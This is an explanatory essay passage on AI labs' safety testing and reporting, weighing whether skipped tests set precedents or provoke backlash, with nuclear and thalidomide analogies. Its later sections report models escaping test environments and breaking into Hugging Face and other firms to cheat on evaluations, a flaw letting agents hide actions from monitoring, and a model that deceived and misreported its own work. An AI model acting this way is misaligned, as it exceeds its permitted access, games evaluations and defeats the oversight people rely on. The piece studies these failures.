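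Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might still not have finished its tests by mid-April, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google did not explicitly confirm either explanation. Its spokesperson had already told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the developers' own evaluations and separate "assurance evaluations" both took place before the release. Google also called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

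Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions that Google had fine-tuned for particular uses, such as coding or cybersecurity. He had more reason to worry than critics of OpenAI's Pro versions did, because fine-tuning changes the model itself and can make it behave quite differently. The original model's test results are therefore a weaker guide to a fine-tuned version than to one that only uses more computation.

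On 28 April Google added to the card that "third-party external testers" had examined the model, but didn't name them. In August it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed the most serious omission, which was that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, though not necessarily before their release. Publishing the card on time wouldn't have solved this problem, because the institute's work couldn't have influenced the decision to release.

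On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted the company to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers and say exactly when each had tested a model. They also asked it to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model.

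The requested definition is central to the dispute. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That can be true if development continued until the final version came out. By the lawmakers' definition, the institute's checks came too late. Their definition is better for judging safety because people can start misusing a model as soon as they have it.

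Google corrected the most visible fault, late reporting, at least once in its next generation. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published the model card and safety results at the same time. Critics gave it credit for this but complained that it still hadn't named the outside testers.

Late reports didn't become normal for OpenAI's main models either. The GPT-6 Astra card is dated 3 September 2026, the day the model was released. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to cover dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra and resemble Deep Research more than the main models do. The appendix puts some safety information on record, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI ran thorough new tests.

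### Models that came with no report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it wouldn't publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a safety report on those two models the same week, so it hadn't stopped publishing reports altogether.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, since o3 was below the High threshold and a weaker model probably is too. But "many benchmarks" doesn't mean all of them, and OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below the company's limits. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those limits. Comparing abilities also leaves out safeguards, and FAR.AI's chemistry trial showed that one model can be easier to misuse than another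 without being more capable.

Like a "pre-frontier" limit that rises with the best current model, the "not a frontier model" reason could cover steadily more dangerous releases. OpenAI didn't rely on it for GPT-5.6, a family with a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. By the reasoning it used for GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have left the cheaper two out of the system card, but it included all three and rated each High for both hacking and biological or chemical danger.

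According to a passage from the card that Zvi quotes, this was the first time OpenAI had given the smaller members of a family a High rating. The rating is also a good reason not to repeat what happened with GPT-4.1, because in 2026 a model can be well behind the best and still be dangerous. The cheaper models did get less testing in places. For example, OpenAI had only Sol answer real past conversations to estimate how often it would break OpenAI's content rules. But testing the flagship more heavily is much easier to defend than publishing nothing about the others. For the next generation, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on 22 September.

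xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. It couldn't use OpenAI's excuse, since it presented Grok 4 as one of the strongest models in the world. It published a card the following month, and cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 later that year. The missing report therefore didn't set a lasting pattern in 2025. The later cards don't settle how much testing xAI had done when it first released Grok 4.

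### Missing tests and missing reports

The omissions that companies corrected were mostly failures to publish. Google published a model card on time for Gemini 3, xAI began publishing model cards, and OpenAI reported on its cheaper models as well as its best one. If a company has already run the tests, publishing the results on time takes little extra work, so these corrections aren't good evidence that anybody tested more.

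Two omissions lasted longer. Google didn't name its outside testers. This is an omission in publication, but it also makes the testing harder to check, because nobody can ask an unnamed tester how long it had to test the model. OpenAI relied on results from the standard model for its Pro versions, which is at least partly an omission in testing. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards that it didn't repeat most tests on Pro. For GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, outsiders know only that it published no separate results. The UK institute's late access was certainly a gap in testing before release, but Google's vagueness about its testers makes it hard to tell whether access was also late for Gemini 3.

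None of this looks like a steady decline. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, is the clearest test so far of whether omissions carry over to a dangerous model. OpenAI published a long system card for it on the day of release. However, the company had tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face that July, so Astra isn't a fair test of what an earlier omission does on its own.

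The idea that omissions spread between companies has a little more support. Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 all came out within about six months, each with a late report or none. Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same spring, was about as short as Google's. But the companies may have been reacting to the same conditions rather than copying each other. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown, and the new American government was openly putting growth ahead of safety rules. Google and OpenAI also gave different reasons for their omissions. If Google had been relying on OpenAI's example, it might have pointed out that OpenAI did the same.

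### Why these cases can't measure the precedent effect

The series of Pro versions is too short to prove much about whether skipping tests on one model leads to skipping them on the next. If we classify o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro as "skipped" and GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro as "tested", three releases in the table followed a skipped one, and OpenAI skipped testing for one of those three (33%). Only one release followed a tested one, and OpenAI skipped testing for it (100%). Taken literally, these rates would mean that skipping tests makes a company much less likely to skip them next time, but they are based on only four releases.

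That conclusion isn't credible, because it depends on how we classify a single model. OpenAI repeated only the biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, so we could reasonably count that version as skipped too. Three out of four skips would then have been followed by another skip, which looks like a strong precedent, but there would be no tested version left to compare them with.

A longer series of releases would be of limited help, because OpenAI's reason for not testing Pro fully would apply to GPT-5.4 Pro even if o3-pro had never existed. To tell whether the earlier omissions set a precedent, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done with GPT-5.4 Pro if it had fully tested the earlier versions. We can't learn that from a record of releases, but we might from internal documents, for example if a manager had justified the omission by pointing to o3-pro.

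Critics also complained after nearly every one of these omissions. If precedent led a company to skip more and criticism led it to skip less, the two effects could roughly cancel and produce a mixed record like this one, in which some practices were corrected and others were not. The same record could also arise if neither had any effect.

We know about these cases because something was visibly missing. Outsiders would not notice if a company put less effort into eliciting a model's capabilities during testing, or dropped a test it had never mentioned. Those cuts are also the most likely to become a habit, since nobody outside the company would complain about them.

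## The argument that a rushed release can provoke a backlash that restores testing

The precedent argument assumes that nothing goes wrong with the under-tested model. A failure could instead lead to more testing of later models. Suppose a company releases a weak model without proper tests, and the model gives users dangerous medical advice or leaks their files. The model is too weak to do much damage, but the failure embarrasses the company. Customers cancel contracts, employees complain or leave, reporters ask which tests the company skipped, and lawmakers hold hearings. The company now expects to lose more from another failure, so L in the two-lab example rises, perhaps enough to make full testing worthwhile. It then tests its next model more thoroughly than it would have if the careless release had gone smoothly.

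This can work even if the company acts only out of self-interest. Rivals also see the losses from the failure and may raise their own estimates of L. Governments that were unwilling to regulate a hypothetical danger may act once voters have read about a real failure. But a lab that has been lucky with every weak model will still be running short tests when it builds its first dangerous one, and will have no reason to distrust them.

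### The warning-shot debate

People in AI policy call an event like this a warning shot, a limited disaster or scare that leads people to act before a much larger one. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* argues that such moments change institutions as well as individuals, and gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in 1957. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says that early writers on AI safety often expected AI to go from seeming fine to catastrophe with no warning, but that this looks less likely now that models have proved good at some things and poor at others.

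Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reports a bleaker version of the argument from the head of an AI company, whom he doesn't name. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell recalls that this executive expects governments to step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regards that as the best case. Russell told NDTV much the same. This is a second-hand account of a private remark, and a disaster on that scale is not the small, early failure that the backlash argument depends on.

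Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects this idea in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. She thinks the usual result of a disaster is "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". In her imagined example, an AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Two readers disagreed in the comments. One cited political science research on "focusing events", which suddenly draw attention to a neglected problem. The other noted that ChatGPT's release had prompted a burst of policymaking without hurting anyone, but conceded that not much of it had lasted.

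*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post, checks several possible disasters against a list of criteria and concludes that it is quite plausible none will produce an adequate response. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises the worry that humanity could pass a point of no return before any convincing warning arrives.

These writers are discussing a much bigger response than better testing. The second post counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers come to want AI development stopped. A scandal that falls well short of that might still persuade a company to give its testers another three weeks, so the writers could be right to be pessimistic and a backlash could still restore some testing. However, their reasons for doubt also apply to smaller responses.

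### What a backlash needs

A failure can provoke a backlash only if people notice it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 a less sophisticated attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led the company to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States. The resulting queues and panic buying led the White House to get involved. The public reacted more to the disruption of daily life than to the attackers' skill.

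A dangerous ability that tests would have found may cause no visible failure, either because nobody tries to misuse the model or because somebody does so without being noticed. The release then looks like a success, and the skipped tests look unnecessary. Backlash will therefore tend to restore tests for embarrassing faults, such as insults and wrong answers, and do least to restore tests for help with weapons, where the first visible failure could be a massacre.

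Someone also has to trace the harm to the model, and then to the missing tests. This would be hard after a pandemic, since scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. A terrorist could spread the work across several accounts and models, and the companies may not have kept the conversations. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies a proposed set of rules to ten real incidents. One was a near-miss with a possible mass-casualty weapon. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Even when a model's role is clear, a company can answer that no reasonable test would have caught the problem.

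A backlash also requires the public to blame the company. After a cyberattack, people may instead blame the country behind it, or decide that they need more AI to defend themselves. Anthropic made the second argument in 2025, after criminals or spies used its programming tool in a hacking campaign. It said it kept developing models that could be misused in this way because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence.

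A backlash may also come too late to restore testing for the next model. A lab that releases a model every two months will already be training the next one when the scandal breaks, and specialist testers take time to hire.

Finally, the change has to last, unlike NASA's rebuilding of its safety staff after Challenger. A failure that does little harm can even make things worse, because staff conclude that they can survive one and treat it as a precedent. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, attributes many industrial accidents to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

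### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that the owner had rushed the reactor into service before it was ready, on the last day of 1978. Waiting one more day would have cost the company a $40 million tax break. This resembles a rushed AI release, although the deadline came from the tax code rather than a rival.

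After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board members later told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that within two months of the accident many in the industry had realized they were wrong to have "equated safety with compliance with regulation". By the end of 1980, every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO.

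INPO inspected each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office. INPO had no legal power over the utilities, so it relied on peer pressure. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed session where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. INPO also gave its reports to an insurer that the utilities sponsored, so the insurer could see how careful its customers were, which dealt with one problem in the earlier insurance argument.

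In *Learning by Accident*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants, because a sudden shutdown strains a reactor's equipment and can lead to a worse accident. They adjusted for factors such as the time since the last refuelling shutdown, when plants do most of their major repairs. Compared with 1976–79, the risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. More than half of the improvement came at least six years after the accident, even though the industry had acted quickly and spent heavily. For example, the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

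David and colleagues can't say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules and inspections after the accident. Shutdowns are an imperfect measure of safety too, since the plant with the lowest shutdown risk before 1980, out of the 47, was the other reactor at Three Mile Island.

Inspection did not always lead to repair. INPO found clear evidence of declining performance at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984 and told the utility's top executives, according to a chronology INPO later gave the regulator. INPO's president later warned that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change, as quoted by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. After more than two years of peer pressure had failed, the NRC used its legal power to order the plant to shut down in 1987.

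The new private inspections also displaced some public ones. In 1982 the NRC cut its special team inspections from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO's inspections in 1991. But in about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. If AI companies set up a similar body after a scandal, testing could improve while the public learned less about it.

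AI companies have weaker reasons to police each other than the utilities had. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought INPO worked partly because the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst member, and because every plant needed the government's permission to operate. Few AI companies need a licence that a regulator could take away. Most American utilities in 1979 also had regional monopolies, so they gained nothing from a neighbour's accident, whereas an AI company might gain a rival's customers.

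### The 1962 drug law after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because the manufacturer's safety data were poor. The manufacturer withdrew its application in late 1961, once the danger was clear. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts that the company had meanwhile sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge. About 20,000 Americans took it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

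Congress unanimously passed a new drug law on 2 October 1962, within about a year of the manufacturer withdrawing thalidomide. It could move this fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, though his main interests were prices and misleading advertisements. After the scandal, he reintroduced his bill with provisions the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* includes a ready-made policy among its criteria because crises tend to favour whatever proposal is already available.

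The law created new testing requirements more than it restored old ones. American companies already had to show that a drug was safe, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, and the law also required them to prove through well-controlled studies that it worked. Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Afterwards, it had to wait for approval, and the FDA had 180 days to decide.

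The FDA also had to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, which took most of a decade, compared with about a year for the law itself. Contractors carried out those tests throughout the 1960s, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024).

Thalidomide met the conditions for a backlash unusually well. The victims were children with missing or shortened limbs, and doctors could trace the injury to one drug. Harm from a misused AI model may be less visible and harder to trace. The United States also already had an agency, the FDA, that could keep a drug off the market, so Congress only had to strengthen it. The FDA could try to recover the tablets, but nobody can recover a model that people have downloaded. The harm from thalidomide was also large, though most of it happened outside the United States.

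Both histories are famous because reform followed. A fair estimate of how often disasters lead to reform would also have to count those that changed little. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives COVID-19 as an example. It puts the excess deaths at 15 to 35 million and argues that governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

### Backlash and precedent in one sum

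A skipped test can lead to either effect, depending on whether anything visibly goes wrong. Let b be the chance that the skip causes a visible failure. If it does, the chance that the company fully tests a later, more dangerous model rises by r. If it doesn't, that chance falls by d, the precedent effect. The expected change is then

b × r − (1 − b) × d.

Skipping the test improves later testing only if b × r is greater than (1 − b) × d, or equivalently, if b is above d/(r + d). If r is 0.5, meaning that a failure raises the chance of full testing by 50 percentage points, and d is 0.05, as in the earlier precedent example, then b must be above 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. With these values, skipping the test lowers the expected chance of full testing later by about 2 points if b is 5%, and raises it by 6 points if b is 20%.

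These figures are invented, but the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Someone who expects frequent public failures and strong reactions will predict that testing recovers. Companies are most tempted to skip tests on harmless models, which are also the least likely to fail badly, and this keeps b low.

A value of 0.5 for r is also generous, since r is an average that includes failures nobody reacts to. Suppose a visible failure raises the chance of full testing by 50 percentage points only if people trace it to the missing tests, blame the company, do so early enough, and bring about a lasting change. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met given the ones before it, all four are met about 24% of the time. Then r falls to 0.12, and the crossover rises from 9% to about 29%.

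The calculation so far leaves out the harm from the failure itself. In the precedent example, skipping tests on the later model did 200 units of expected harm. With b at 20% and r back at 0.5, skipping tests today makes the later skip 6 points less likely, which prevents 12 units of expected harm. But it also brings a 20% chance of a visible failure now, so if that failure would do more than 60 units of harm, today's skip does more expected harm than it prevents. With b at 10%, the threshold falls to 10 units, a thousandth of the 10,000-unit disaster the tests are meant to prevent.

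However, r probably depends on how bad the failure is. A model that insults a few customers does little harm, but it is unlikely to make a company rebuild its weapons tests. A failure shocking enough to have that effect may do more harm than the extra testing would prevent.

### The objection to relying on harm

The backlash argument is a forecast of how people will react. It gives a company no reason to skip a test, because testing can show whether a model is dangerous without hurting anyone. Hardly anybody proposes careless releases as a strategy, and the executive in Russell's story was only predicting a disaster.

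A more realistic danger is that outsiders use the forecast as an excuse not to object when a company releases a weak model untested. A backlash consists of people objecting, so if customers, reporters and lawmakers all wait for the system to correct itself, r shrinks and the forecast fails. Elmore similarly argues that a disaster helps only in proportion to the work campaigners have already done to explain the risk.

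Her first objection, though, is that it is callous to hope for disasters that make a campaigner's job easier. The people hurt have not agreed to it and may gain nothing from the better tests that follow. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. The researchers call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's view that governments neglect their duty when they let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

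One could reply that a small harm now is worth accepting if it prevents a much larger one, as in the sum above. That might justify some relief that an accident led to reform. It is a much weaker reason to let the accident happen, because the accident would certainly do harm but might not lead to reform. One of Elmore's commenters suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when the public and politicians pay attention for whatever reason. This avoids the moral problem, but it also removes any need for a careless release.

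Other dangerous industries have ways to learn from failures before anyone gets hurt. Nuclear plants, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), must report any event that could have caused a fault in the reactor's backup cooling system, even if no fault occurred and the system wasn't needed. The paper proposes that AI companies report incidents to a government agency in a similar way. Incidents would be judged against the safety claims a company made for its model. The paper concedes that this would encourage companies to claim as little as possible, to have fewer incidents to report.

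## What happened to testing after public failures

AI companies have had several embarrassing public failures since 2023, and what they did next is evidence for or against the backlash argument. A case supports the argument if better testing would have caught the fault, people blamed the company, and the company tested its later models more thoroughly as a result. Most cases meet only some of these conditions.

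### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a rival called Bard. "The race starts today," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was insulting and threatening some of its first users. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

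Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the company couldn't have discovered such things in the lab. That is hard to accept, since Roose found them just by continuing to talk. Microsoft also had some warning, because in November 2022 someone complained on its support forum that a test version of the chatbot was rude. In 2024 Microsoft first denied and then confirmed to the Times that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before the Deployment Safety Board, its joint body with OpenAI, had reviewed the trial. Limited testing therefore probably contributed to the failure, and the timing suggests that Google was part of the reason for the hurry.

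The day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, because long sessions confused the model. It began raising the limits four days later. The limits fixed the product, but Microsoft made no visible change to how it tested before a release. In March the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team, though it kept its central Office of Responsible AI. The layoffs were part of wider cuts that Microsoft had announced before the launch, so they weren't a response to Bing, but the scandal didn't prevent them.

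The scandal also can't be why GPT-4 got six months of testing before its own release that March, since most of that testing came before it. In February 2024 Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, told some users to worship it. Microsoft blamed people who wrote prompts to get around its safeguards, and added more filters.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. It praised some who said they had stopped taking their medication. People posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

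OpenAI then published an unusually frank explanation. It had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. Before the launch, it ran its usual automated tests and tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the results from the automated tests and the user trial looked good.

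OpenAI lacked the right test, so another week of the same tests would have produced the same good numbers. It also gave too little weight to the people who had noticed something wrong. OpenAI didn't mention a rival's release or a deadline in its explanation, so this case supports the backlash argument more than the claim that competition causes cuts to testing.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early. It also said it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

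OpenAI kept the new test for its next major release, GPT-5, that August. In the system card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts meant to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. Among failures of released products, this is the closest match to the backlash argument. Users could see the fault and trace it to one update, and OpenAI added the test it had lacked. But as the argument's critics would expect, any user could notice this fault, and the episode gave OpenAI no particular reason to spend longer testing whether its models would help with weapons.

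Customers can also punish a company for removing a fault. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested because they had found the older model warmer. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and made GPT-5 friendlier, but said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

The courts may matter more in the long run. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint cites the single week of safety tests before GPT-4o's original launch in 2024. OpenAI denies liability. If a court held a company liable for hurried testing, every lab would have to raise its estimate of L, the loss it expects from a failure.

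### Grok's repeated failures

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X, so its failures are easy to see. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. The company promised to stop staff from changing the instructions without review, to publish them, and to monitor Grok around the clock.

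Two months later, in July, Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts. This time xAI said that an update to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. In both cases xAI had changed a product already in use, so longer tests before the original release wouldn't have helped. Testing each change before it went live probably would have, at least in July, and the public failure in May had already shown xAI the risk of careless changes.

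The reaction did xAI little harm. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. The day after the worst of the posts, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, without a system card. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with three of its competitors. L may have seemed quite low to a lab in that position.

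Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI could have learned of this problem without better testing, because the news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. This time the reaction was much stronger. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. X first restricted the image tool to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Weeks later, Reuters reporters still got such images in some of their attempts.

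xAI's announced fixes were mostly changes to instructions, filters and access. Its first system cards, which followed Grok 4, are the better evidence of a change before release, although critics had demanded those cards for reasons that went beyond Grok's posts. Three scandals in nine months suggest that a company can fix each fault in turn without doing much to look for the next one.

### Models that escaped during tests

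In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other companies then disclosed. On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August Meta said its Muse model had got into another company's systems during hacking tests run by the security firm Irregular, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test.

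No public release caused any of these incidents, so they aren't evidence for or against the original argument, which is about careless releases. They are relevant to the broader claim that a public failure at any stage makes companies more careful. They also complicate that claim, because the tests themselves created the danger, and one way to prevent a repeat is to test less. Anthropic did temporarily stop many of its evaluations that involved internet access.

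Rushing probably contributed to what happened at OpenAI, where executives had reportedly responded to staff warnings about monitoring by insisting that the tests go ahead quickly. The evidence that rushing played a part is weaker at other companies. Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, so their incidents may share a cause that had little to do with how rushed either company was.

Several of these incidents could easily have stayed hidden. Anthropic found its cases by going back through 141,000 test runs. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

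The breach also changed what rival companies said in public. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was the attack on Hugging Face (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, supported his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, disagreed (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Rivals had not responded in a comparable way to Bing's and Grok's failures.

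### OpenAI's pauses

Only some of the safety work the companies did next was evaluation. Containment, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, limits the damage a model can cause while the company trains or tests it. Slower training gives staff more time, but they may not spend it on testing. A backlash could therefore lead to better containment and slower training without changing evaluation much.

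OpenAI worked on containment first. After the breach, it temporarily stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. It isolated its networks more strictly, reduced systems' default access and kept more detailed security logs. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

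OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this training on hold for longer while it carried out smaller runs and evaluated how the models behaved. This part of the response added evaluation before the main training rather than in the last days before a launch. A problem found this early is cheaper to fix because the company hasn't yet paid for the large run or promised customers a date.

The new monitoring system looks for signs such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI wants alerts within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. A rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids this extra computing, so competition could weaken the safeguard once it gets less attention.

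Tighter security didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

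Here OpenAI was evaluating its containment rather than its models. It learned that the containment had gaps, which is valuable, but the exercise provides little evidence about whether the next model will lie to users or help someone make a weapon.

Outsiders also checked some of this work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for three weeks.

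### A model that failed its tests

The clearest sign that evaluation had gained influence at OpenAI is its decision in late September 2026 to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra and handle harder tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes described its own work inaccurately, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

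Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it told users about its work. This roughly matches what OpenAI had promised after the flattery episode, that deception and unreliability could block a launch. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI had given good numbers more weight than testers' doubts.

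It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face breach caused the decision. The fault Jain described, a model exceeding its authority, is close to what had gone wrong that summer, so launching the model would have been very embarrassing. But OpenAI might have held it back even without the breach. In 2024 it had already planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o if the last tests alarmed it.

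OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September and still had a new flagship to sell. The decision would be harder if a model failed while a rival was clearly ahead and OpenAI had nothing recent to offer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given outsiders more access. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), they have since started work. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside testers have a similar aim. If these arrangements last, they address a problem that a few extra days of testing can't solve. An assessor who already works inside the company can begin the kind of experiments that Apollo Research had no time to develop for Opus 4.6.

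Ball quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators weaken that control only if they can publish what the company would rather leave out.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) against theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

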